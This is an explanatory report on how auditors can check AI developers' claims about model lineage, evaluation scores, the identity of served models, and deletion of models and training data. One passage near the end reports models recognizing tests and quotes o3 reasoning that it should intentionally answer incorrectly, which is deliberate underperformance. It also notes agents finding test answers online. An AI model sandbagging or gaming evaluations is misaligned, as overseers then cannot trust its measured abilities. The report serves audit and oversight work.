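Independence tests take little enough compute to run on every pair of models in an inventory. Fifty declared models make 1,225 pairs. If most were unrelated, a p-value threshold of 0.01 would produce about 12 false matches, but the p-values of related models are usually so small that the auditor can set the threshold at one in a billion. The auditor should also compare each model with public ones, which may reveal an undeclared parent. If two declared models are related and the records do not show how, they may share an ancestor that the developer did not declare.

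Auditors need more restraint with membership tests, because screening 10,000 articles at a 1 percent false-positive rate would flag about 100 even if none were in the training data. It is better to test one collection, choose a fair comparison set before looking at any results, and treat a positive result as grounds for demanding the underlying data. Fine-tuning after pretraining does not necessarily erase the signal. Banaei and colleagues found that 89 percent of the average effect remained after they put their model through OLMo's full post-training.

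All these tests need a model that the auditor can load or query. They can expose an undeclared parent model or dataset used to build that model, but they cannot detect a separate model that is stored on an unlisted drive and has no declared descendants.

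## Checking reported evaluation results

An auditor who can load or query a model can also check the test results its developer has published, but many of these results are too vague to check. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, examined whether an outsider could verify 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only what the developer had released with each claim. The study graded each claim on six fields that together measure its reproducibility. Only 21 percent, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and outsiders' lack of access to the materials behind the test.

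A claim that fails the rubric may still be true, but readers have to trust the developer. Sixty-one claims is a small sample. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated a larger one of 412 claims, taken from model cards (the short documents that accompany published models) and from reports by HELM, a benchmarking project. Good evidence supported 38.1 percent of all the claims, but only 26.3 percent of those about safety.

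### What goes into a score

The claim "model M scored S on test T" has six parts that an auditor can check separately:

| Part | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the exact checkpoint, and its number format |
| Prompt and tools | System prompt, tools, sampling settings and length limits |
| Test items | Hash of the full question set, and a list of who had seen it |
| Outputs | Raw answers, including refusals, errors and timeouts |
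| Grader | Grading code or grading model, its instructions and each decision |
| Other runs | A record of every run anyone started, including abandoned ones |

In 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Meta had tuned that version for conversational style, and it differed substantially from the released model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If Meta had published a checkpoint hash beside each score, readers could have seen that the scores came from different models.

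OpenAI's reported score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, was in doubt because OpenAI had funded the test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The access does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but anyone relying on the score would want to know about it.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 102,000 published results. Of the scores it tracked, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. In paired reports, outside evaluators supplied 16.6 percent of these details and developers supplied none. For 98.2 percent of combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to compare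 it with. Where several organizations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5 percent about half the time.

Grading errors can also hurt the developer. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite a scoring bug in one set of software tasks that lowered the measured ability of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percent. They recommend that the log of each test include the grader's input, instructions and decision alongside the model's answer.

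### Fixing the plan before the test

An auditor can check a score much more thoroughly if the developer prepares for it:

1. Before the test, the developer commits to the weights and to a plan that covers every part in the table, the number of runs, and the rule for choosing which run to report.
2. It logs each run when the run starts, in a log with an outside witness.
3. It hashes the raw outputs as soon as the test software writes them.
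4. Once the developer has sealed all of this, a random draw picks the questions that the auditor will re-run.

Without the second step, a developer could restart an unpromising run and report only the last one. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which is about testing AI research agents, sets a fixed budget for the chance of a false success and counts every test against it, including unfinished ones. A developer that keeps restarting therefore uses up its budget.

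*SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that plan experiments, followed most of this procedure. Its researchers committed to the test's random seeds in advance using salted hashes. An audit afterward found one record for each planned run and confirmed that the intended model had answered all 21,134 calls. Repeating evaluations on a second server gave bit-identical results. However, the researchers forgot to include the preregistration documents in the first set of hashes. They recorded the documents' hashes only after the run, from a version uploaded beforehand. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) avoids such gaps by automatically recording in every log which version of the code ran and whether it had unsaved changes.

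Re-grading is usually cheap, so the auditor can check the grading of every stored answer. Re-running the model costs more, but a small sample goes a long way. To raise a score by 3 points by altering answers, a developer has to alter at least 3 percent of them. If the auditor re-runs 100 random questions, the chance that at least one altered answer is among them is:

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

Some developers do not publish example questions from tests of chemical or biological knowledge, possibly because the questions could reveal dangerous information. A related problem is showing that a developer tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. For this, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that a third party check the work and vouch for it publicly.

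### Runs that the developer did not report

A developer can report a genuine score and still mislead readers by hiding the other attempts. Before one Llama 4 release, Meta privately tested 27 variants on a leaderboard and released the best. Suppose 27 variants are all exactly as good as a rival, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking significantly better through luck. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one looked better would be:

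1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75 percent

Variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the real effect is smaller. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants count as 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how alike they are. Outsiders don't know how many variants there were or how similar they were, so for any published lead, Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants there could have been, at each level of similarity, without undermining the lead.

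They applied this to 394 claims that one model beat the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tested only one variant, so the ranking was weak evidence whether or not there were hidden runs. One of the other three leads was no longer significant if the developer had tested three or more variants.

Selective reporting may not be the norm. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' performance on benchmarks that leading developers report and on benchmarks they don't, and found no statistically significant sign of strategic reporting. But a comparison across many models could easily miss one developer that reported only its best run. An auditor with a complete log can check for this by counting the runs.

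### Why the same question can get different answers

When the auditor re-runs a question, the model may give a different answer even though the developer was honest. Some of the variation is deliberate, because models usually choose each token partly at random. Recording the random seed removes most of that variation. The rest comes from rounding differences, which also complicate the replay of training. A busy server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the rounding. A tiny difference may then change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model chooses, and everything after that token can differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice turned off, and gave 80 different answers.

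Their method, Token-DiFR, tolerates these differences. The auditor feeds the recorded answer back through a trusted copy of the model, so one early difference cannot derail the rest. At each position the model gives every possible token i a score, ℓᵢ. The software adds random noise gᵢ, which the seed determines, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total. If the recorded token is c, the auditor computes:

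gap = max(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

If the auditor's best token has a total of 7.31 and the recorded one 7.30, the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. A gap of 3 would be much more suspicious. More than 98 percent of tokens normally match exactly and have a gap of zero, so the auditor averages the gap over many tokens.

In tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, Token-DiFR could distinguish a 4-bit copy of a model from the 16-bit original almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method did worse when Karvonen and colleagues accepted several types of GPU as legitimate. In that setting, the basic version could not reliably detect that the 30-billion-parameter model was running at a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The problem went away when the check used the same hardware and software as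 the developer.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit copy, because the developer also records a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, which somebody else may have written, so evaluation answers copied from the answer key could pass this check. An auditor should also check whether the model would have chosen those tokens.

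Auditors may be able to replay an evaluation exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that an auditor can get identical results with unmodified software if they know the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the developer split the model among chips, and the size of each batch. This failed only for a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor. For one part of a 4-billion-parameter model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models.

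Cankaya estimates that replaying 3,200 random sequences would catch a developer that misreports 0.1 percent of its records with a probability of about 96 percent, using roughly 30 processors for a day. The 3,200 sequences come from only 50 batches, however. If the false records all sat together in whole batches, the chance would fall to:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5 percent

An auditor who wants the higher figure should draw each sequence from a different batch, but exact replay may then require the details of 3,200 batches.

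### Testing secret weights with secret questions

Replay requires the weights, which developers rarely hand over. The auditor may also want to keep the questions secret so that the developer cannot train on them. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a shielded part of a computer whose memory even the operating system cannot read, so it can protect both the weights and the questions.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how outsiders can know what an enclave is running. As the machine starts, its hardware hashes each piece of software it loads, then signs the hashes with a built-in key to produce a signed statement called an attestation. The auditor checks the signature with the hardware maker's public key and compares the hashes with those of software both sides have inspected.

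*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a hardware enclave to let a developer and an auditor run a test without trusting each other. The enclave starts from public software and creates an encryption key, and the hardware attests to both. The developer encrypts its weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the auditor does the same with the questions and grading code. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The attestation is published in a public log. Releasing only one result protects the questions and weights, but nobody can later check the answers for grading errors unless the enclave also saves an encrypted copy of them.

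The prototype used Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where the model had to run on ordinary processors. Without an enclave, that cost 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, and the enclave roughly doubled the cost again:

| | In the enclave | On a GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

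Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with GPUs that support enclaves. In 2025, enclaves did not support several GPUs working together, which a leading model needs. To fit the model into memory, Schnabl and colleagues used a compressed copy, which scored lower. An enclave can attest that a compressed copy came from the full model, but the score still measures only the copy's performance.

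All of this depends on the hardware maker. If somebody stole its signing key, they could forge attestations for tests that were never run. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from enclaves or tamper with them. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation requires specific chips and moves trust from the developer to the chip vendor's keys and firmware. An attestation is hardly independent evidence if the developer also makes the chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one of those enclaves could then leak the weights or the questions.

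### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof can also show that a committed model produced a given answer, and it relies on mathematics instead of a hardware maker. These proofs have become much cheaper. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds for one pass through Llama 2 7B in measurements by *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a newer system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve:

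| System | Model | Time to make a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401B | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3 0.6B | 450 seconds, covering a sample of the computation | Intended, but not yet fully proved |

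A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the answer and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. For a test with 10,000 answers of that length, the proofs would cost the developer about $640 and take 11 days on one GPU. Sable suits open models, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only one token per proof. That is enough for a multiple-choice question if the model immediately answers with a single letter. At the reported speed, proving the answers to 10,000 such questions with 1,024-token prompts would take about 26 hours on one GPU.

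Sable and FlashProve, like zkLLMPoT, prove results about a whole-number version of the model. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5 32B, this version's first choice of token matched the original's 86.3 percent of the time. The developer should therefore publish the whole-number version's score. The two versions may still score similarly, since their scores on two standard tests were within 1.7 points of each other for two other models.

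Song's system does not change the developer's usual software and proves randomly chosen parts of its computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also tests proofs of sampled layers, on models from GPT-2 up to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, though the largest test was a single run. Sampling works well against a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model throughout. It is less suited to checking test scores, because changing one token can turn a wrong answer into a right one. At Song's default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. Stricter settings are possible but require more computation for the proofs.

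### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A sound evaluation score is weak evidence of how a service performs if the provider runs a different model or configuration after the test. Song lists ways a provider could save money by doing this, including using a smaller model, lower numerical precision, a shorter context window and a cheaper system prompt.

The most direct check uses a hash. The developer publishes the hash of the tested checkpoint at release, and the auditor compares it with the hash of the files on the machines that serve customers. This works only if the auditor can be sure that those machines use those files. Attestable audits provide this assurance, because the enclave that serves users will not load a model whose hash does not match the test record. It then attaches an attestation to each answer. However, the same enclave would have to serve every customer, which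 is too slow and expensive with the 2025 prototype.

An auditor can also compare the service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the tested model. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues describe, the auditor collects answers from both and checks statistically whether they could come from the same model. In another, the auditor takes one answer from the service and about 100 from the copy for each prompt, then works out where the service's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. Both tests work through an ordinary customer account, which makes it harder for the developer to give the auditor special treatment.

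A mismatch can be an accident. Some companies served versions of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, that were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version in how they used tools. A bug in Anthropic's service once kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. The auditor also has to decide how much difference to allow, since providers often serve a lower-precision version. *IMMACULATE* (2026) makes this limit explicit. The provider commits to its full-precision model and then proves, for the queries an auditor picks, how much the served version differed from it. Any such check covers only the period in which the auditor collected the answers, so the auditor has to repeat it at unpredictable times.

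### Bad tests, rehearsals and models that notice

The records of an evaluation can all be accurate even if the test is poor. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found the answers to security challenges in online blogs, and cite a finding that maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a programming test. Full logs let an auditor see an agent visiting such a blog, but they don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built a model whose accuracy provably exceeded 99 percent on a fixed set of audit questions but was below 30 percent on new questions of the same kind. The auditor should therefore choose new questions after the developer has committed to the weights.

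Fresh questions also make it less useful to practice the test beforehand. A developer could run the test many times on machines outside the logged system, pick the best variant, and only then commit to a plan. The official log would accurately record one run but omit the earlier ones. To find those, auditors would need to account for the developer's other computers.

The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* cites research in which models recognized tests better than chance. Kirgis and colleagues quote a log in which OpenAI's o3 expected a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". An auditor found this only because the model wrote down its reasoning. Hashes, replay and attestation would show no change, because the same weights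 produce both the careful answers in the test and whatever the model does afterward. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioral tests cannot verify that a model has no hidden objectives, however well the developer documents the tests.

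## Checking a claim that data or a model was deleted

When a developer says it has deleted a model or its training data, the auditor has nothing to load and can't run checks that rely on a model's scores. No test can prove that no copy of a file remains. The auditor can still ask exactly what the developer did, look for traces that contradict its account, and decide how far to trust whoever confirms it. The auditor first needs to know what the developer means by "deleted", because people use the word for four different things.

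### Four meanings of deletion

Deleting a file may mean only removing its name from a listing, which leaves the data on the disk. It may also mean making one stored copy, or every copy, unreadable by overwriting it or destroying its decryption key. Or it may mean removing the file's influence on other models.

Suppose a regulator orders a developer to delete checkpoint 17-A because the developer trained it on illegally collected data. The full 14 TB checkpoint is in rented object storage, with a nightly snapshot and a backup in another region. The machines that serve customers hold the checkpoint's 2 TB of weights, and an engineer has a copy of them on a portable drive. Another team has fine-tuned 17-A into a customer-service model.

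| What the developer does | What it can then truthfully say | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the name from the main store | "17-A is no longer in our model library" | The data, the snapshot and all other copies |
| Overwrites the main copy, or destroys its key | "Nobody can recover 17-A from that copy" | The backup, the serving machines' copy and the portable drive |
| Destroys every copy | "We no longer hold 17-A" | The customer-service model |
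| Deletes that model too, or rebuilds it from new weights and clean data | "None of our models derives from 17-A" | Anything outsiders have copied |

Each of these statements can be true while the one below it is false.

A developer can also remove the influence of data and still keep the data. In a lawsuit brought by Daniel Gilbert, an author who opted out of the $1.5 billion settlement, Anthropic says it did this with its pirated books. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026), the company says it used the books in research training runs from 2021. It says it halted a run in October 2022, removed the books from the data and started over, at a cost of about $5 million, and that the new model became Claude 1. Anthropic still had the files years later, so the settlement required it to destroy them.

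These are the company's own statements, but they are specific enough to check. The job scheduler's records should show one run stopping in October 2022 and another starting from random weights, and the pirated books should appear in only one of the two datasets' manifests.

Retraining a model from scratch without the disputed data is the surest way to remove the data's influence. Fine-tuning a model until it stops repeating a text takes less compute, but it may only suppress the text, and membership tests miss too many training texts for a negative result to show that the influence is gone. If a developer says it retrained a model from newly initialized weights, the auditor can compare the old and new models with an independence test like that of Zhu and colleagues. The test requires both sets of weights, so the auditor has to run it before the developer destroys the old ones. It doesn't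 show whether the developer used the disputed data again, so the auditor has to check the training transcript for that.

### What remains after an ordinary deletion

On most computers, deleting a file removes its entry from the file system, which indexes where each file's data lies, and marks the space as free. On a magnetic disk, the data stays until something else overwrites it, so an examiner with a full disk image may recover the whole file. Even after the contents are gone, the file system's records may hold the file's name, size and dates. A leftover record of a 2 TB file called 17-A is good evidence that the drive once held a file of that name and size, but it doesn't show what the file contained.

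AI data centers mostly use flash drives, which cannot overwrite data in place. The drive writes the new version somewhere else and erases the old one later, so somebody who overwrites a single file may leave the original on the chip. The operating system usually signals to the drive which space is free, and the drive may then return zeros for that space whether or not it has erased anything. To check, an examiner may have to read the chips directly, which is of little use if the drive encrypts everything it stores.

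In rented cloud storage nobody but the provider can reach the disks, so the examiner depends on records:

- **Snapshots and older versions.** The auditor should ask for a list of every snapshot and hidden older version, including those copied to other accounts.
- **Backups.** Companies usually let backups expire on a schedule instead of editing them. If they keep backups for 90 days, a file deleted today still exists in three months, and the claim should give the date when the last backup expires.
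- **Access logs.** If somebody copied all 14 TB to another account the day before the deletion, the deletion removed only one copy. Some providers record individual reads and deletions only if the customer has turned that logging on.
- **Bills.** At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, one 14 TB checkpoint costs $280 a month to store and a hundred cost $28,000.

An auditor can easily find a $28,000 drop in the monthly bill but could miss a $280 drop among the ordinary changes in a large account. Either drop would show only that one account now stores less than before.

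### Overwriting a drive or destroying a key

In the United States, the usual standard for erasing storage is NIST's Special Publication 800-88, which has three levels. Clearing a drive means overwriting it with ordinary commands, which defeats simple recovery tools. Purging makes recovery infeasible even in a laboratory, and many drives have a built-in command for it. Destroying the drive, for example by shredding it, makes recovery equally infeasible and leaves the drive unusable.

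The current version, Revision 2, came out in September 2025. It leaves most device-by-device instructions to other standards and concentrates on how an organization should run an erasure program and check the results. It separates verification, which means checking that the erasure finished properly (for example, that the drive reported success), from validation, which means deciding whether the outcome justifies treating the data as gone. The guide also includes a sample certificate with the device's serial number, the method, the tool, and the names of the people who did the work. An auditor can follow up on such a certificate, but not on a letter saying that a company has destroyed "all copies", because the certificate identifies a particular drive that someone can test.

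One simple test is to read random parts of the wiped drive. Suppose a 2 TB copy of the weights survives on a 30 TB drive. It fills a fifteenth of the space, so the chance that 100 random reads find it is:

1 − (14/15)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9 percent

The same test would almost always miss a surviving 80 MB evaluation file. It also works only if the wipe wrote a known pattern such as zeros. If the wipe wrote random data, an auditor could not distinguish it from encrypted weights.

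Destroying an encryption key is much faster than overwriting a large data store. If a developer encrypted a checkpoint before storing it and then destroys the key, nobody can read the file or any snapshot or backup encrypted under that key. NIST accepts this as a way of purging data, but warns that a backup or escrowed copy of the key could still unlock the data.

A typical key is 32 bytes long, so destroying it means the developer has to prove that 32 bytes are gone instead of 14 TB. But 32 bytes fit in an email or on a slip of paper, so the evidence is only as good as the record of the key's copies. It is strongest if a hardware module created the key and never allowed anyone to export it, and if the module's log covers the key's whole life. If engineers could download the key, its destruction proves little. The auditor also has to ask about decrypted copies of the weights, because the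 machines that ran 17-A for customers had to decrypt them first. Cloud services often impose a waiting period during which the account holder can cancel a key's destruction, so the auditor should check that this period has ended.

### Companies that confirm their own deletions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. The FTC accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts and of misleading users about facial recognition. A 2021 order required the company to delete those photos, along with any models or algorithms it had developed from users' photos. A 2022 order required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to delete data that they had collected through a weight-loss app for children from users under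 13 without proper parental consent, and the models they had built with it.

Both orders covered not only the data files but also any models built even partly from the data. But the companies themselves confirmed the deletion, in compliance reports or statements sworn under penalty of perjury. A sworn statement is stronger evidence than an ordinary letter because a named person risks prosecution for lying. It doesn't help if that person honestly doesn't know about a remaining copy, such as one on a contractor's server.

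Facebook also relied on certificates in the Cambridge Analytica case. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users from a researcher who had collected it through a personality quiz app. After a newspaper reported on this in December 2015, Facebook demanded that the researcher and the firm delete the data, and both certified that they had. In March 2018 a whistleblower and several news organizations said that copies still existed.

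Facebook then sent forensic examiners to the firm's London office, but the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, asked them to withdraw so they would not compromise its own investigation. The regulator got a warrant, searched the office and seized the servers. Its reports describe the firm's efforts to delete the data and signs that some of it may have survived. An inspection when the firm signed its certificate might have found such signs much earlier. In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it, but by then the firm was bankrupt.

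### The certificate due from Anthropic

The settlement over pirated books also relies on the company's word. Anthropic had thirty days, until August 19, 2026, to destroy the downloaded files, and then owed the authors' lawyers a written certificate. No public report of the certificate had appeared by early October, but Anthropic may still have met the deadline, since it owes the certificate to the lawyers and not to the public.

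The settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, reports that both sides consider the agreement in effect, assuming no late appeal goes forward. The site has no news about the files. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes one such appeal, which a class member filed on August 31. Unlike the two earlier appeals over lawyers' fees, it challenges the settlement itself, including the exclusion of books without registered copyrights.

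Anthropic may not have to destroy everything yet. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) describes the deadline as thirty days after final judgment or the end of any duty to preserve the files for litigation. Several cases could create such a duty, including Gilbert's. Writer Beware also mentions joined lawsuits by 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement. A useful certificate would therefore list the files Anthropic had kept and the case that required keeping each one.

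Other copies exist outside the company. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, Anthropic handed over all the files it had downloaded as part of the lawsuit's evidence, and the authors' lawyers and experts used them to compile the list of eligible books. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a court ordered the company to give the text of both collections to music publishers in a separate case. The destruction clause is a promise by Anthropic, so even full compliance would not show that these copies were gone.

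Anthropic made a filing in the Gilbert case on August 19, the day the thirty days ran out. In it, PayAuthors reports, Anthropic says it still uses text from Library Genesis as reference data for a filter that blocks Claude from producing passages that match existing works. The clause, as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, covers "any copies that originate from the torrented copies". A duty to preserve evidence would explain why Anthropic kept the text, but not why it was still using it. The company may read the clause more narrowly, or may have planned to replace the text. An auditor should ask which, because a search limited to the original book files would miss the text used by the filter.

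Finding a book's text on Anthropic's computers would not necessarily contradict the certificate either, because the company also bought and scanned millions of printed books. *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit* notes that scanned copies are exempt from destruction. Anthropic says it later bought a printed copy of Gilbert's book for training, so an examiner who found its text would have to work out whether it came from the scan or the pirated file.

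The plaintiffs' experts could have made a better check possible by hashing every file that Anthropic produced in the lawsuit. For seven million files, a list of 32-byte hashes would take up only 224 MB. Anthropic could have searched its storage for matches and reported the results with the certificate. This would have found exact copies of the originals, but finding cleaned or tokenized versions requires company records of which datasets came from which files. Andrews, in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, reads the case as a warning to companies without a strong system for tracking where their data came from.

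### Why OpenAI deleted Books1 and Books2

Sometimes the parties agree that a company deleted something but dispute why. Courts can punish a party for destroying evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit, but deleting unused files is normal.

In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, and used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022, and authors sued the following year. Stein (2026) recounts in *Opinion & Order* how the company's explanation for the deletion changed.

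In a March 2024 letter, which the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reproduces in part, OpenAI's outside lawyers wrote that the company had stopped training on the datasets in late 2021 and had deleted them "due to their non-use". The lawyers added that OpenAI was still looking for copies and, in case it found none, was gathering information about what the datasets had contained. OpenAI repeated the non-use explanation to the court in April.

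In January 2025 Michael Trinh, an OpenAI lawyer, testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision. OpenAI's attorney then stopped the questions by invoking attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. The company argued that its reasons for the deletion were privileged, but in May it assured the magistrate judge that it would not block questions about non-use. When the authors asked in June for testimony on all the reasons, OpenAI withdrew its two letters and filed new versions that omitted non-use. In July it told the authors that it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons.

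Magistrate Judge Wang ruled on November 24, 2025, that OpenAI had waived the privilege. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* summarizes the reasoning. Privilege does not protect facts, so it "strains credulity" that every reason for the deletion was privileged. Even if they all were, OpenAI could not give a reason and then claim privilege over it when the authors wanted to examine it. OpenAI had also put its state of mind in question by denying that it had infringed copyright willfully. The order covered 2022 messages with in-house lawyers that discussed the reasons for the deletion or mentioned Library Genesis.

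District Judge Stein set that order aside on February 6, 2026. In Stein's view, the statement about non-use revealed no legal advice, so OpenAI had not given up its right to keep legal advice secret. Stein called the company's claim that it had no unprivileged reasons "inartful" and its instruction to Trinh not to answer a question about unprivileged facts "improper", but did not think either justified a waiver. OpenAI also had not put its state of mind at issue just by denying willfulness, especially as it had promised not to argue that it believed its conduct was legal. That promise could be expensive, because a successful good-faith defense can limit damages to $200 per infringement, while willful infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work.

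Under the November ruling, the authors could have read what OpenAI and its lawyers wrote to each other at the time, which is probably the best evidence of motive. The February ruling leaves them with the facts around the decision. They can still use those facts to test OpenAI's official reason, non-use, because it concerns files rather than legal advice. Access logs may show when anyone last opened the datasets. Non-use would be a poor explanation for deleting these two if OpenAI had kept dozens of other datasets that nobody had opened since 2021, and a much better one if it had a standing rule to delete anything unused for six months. Even if non-use was a real reason, it may not have been the only one. OpenAI told the magistrate judge that its letters were never meant to give every reason.

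An auditor who may later need to know why a developer deleted something should have the developer log the reason, the approver and the retention rule at the time of deletion. The developer would find it much harder to claim legal privilege over an engineer's routine log entry than over an exchange with a lawyer.

OpenAI found versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, so whatever it did in 2022 had not removed every copy. The authors say the recovered versions are incomplete. Anyone with a manifest made before the deletion could check this. Stein treated the handover as support for the magistrate judge's finding that the authors had not shown the lawyers' messages were meant to conceal a crime. Both judges also found too few facts to support the authors' theory that the deletion unlawfully destroyed evidence.

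### Proving that a machine has been wiped

These confirmations all depend on someone's honesty or on surviving traces. A proof of secure erasure instead tests the device itself. The auditor has the device fill its whole memory with random data and then read parts of that data back. If the random data takes up all the space, nothing else can remain there.

The engineering company Amodo Design tested this on AI hardware. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* considers two ways to supply the data. Sending the 500 TB for a full rack over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours. Amodo instead sends a short seed from which the device generates the data. This avoids the network delay, but a device set up to cheat could keep the seed and its old files, and calculate each answer only when the auditor asks for it.

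To prevent this, the method makes the data slow to calculate. Each memory location n gets a value, L(n), which depends on the values of several earlier locations, p₁ to pₖ:

L(n) = H( n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ) )

To recalculate a missing value, the device first has to recalculate the values it depends on, and so on back through the chain. The auditor works out a few values beforehand, asks for them at random and allows a millisecond for each reply. On Amodo's processor, the number of hashes a cheating device could compute in that time is:

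40.9 million per second × 0.001 seconds = 40,900

Amodo chose a structure in which replacing a missing value takes at least 65,536 hashes, so the device cannot finish in time. The margin is not large. A processor twice as fast as the auditor assumed could compute about 82,000 hashes and pass without erasing anything, though a time limit shorter than a millisecond would restore the margin. The auditor therefore has to know what hardware is in the machine. The machine also has to be disconnected from other computers, because a hidden one nearby could supply the answers over a data center network, which can carry a message in microseconds.

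The extra structure makes the wipe slow. Only values that are hard to recalculate can stay in memory, and the device has to compute many others along the way. Filling 130 gibibytes (GiB) in this way would take about 2,000 times as many hashes as there are values to store, or more than 61 hours on one processor. Splitting the memory into pieces and filling them in parallel brings the time down to something practical:

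| Device | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer | More than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB memory wiped, and all of an attached drive | Measured |
| One 1 TB flash drive | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| NVIDIA GB200 server tray, without disks | 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests on smaller hardware |
| GB200 system with 15 TB of disks | More than 24 hours | Scaled up from the 1 TB drive |

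Disk write speed is the bottleneck. Amodo's drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 GiB and averaged only 160 MiB per second over the full terabyte. Writing to several drives at once might help. The figures are also not yet settled, since samdorey corrected an earlier version of the results that left out part of the security requirement.

A wipe can never cover all of the memory, because the wiping program has to be stored somewhere. Amodo expects to get the unwiped portion below 1 GiB with a minimal operating system, although the GPU drivers need more work. That is less than a thousandth the size of the 2 TB of weights, so the model would not fit there, but an 80 MB evaluation file would, as would a 32-byte key to an encrypted copy of the model on another machine.

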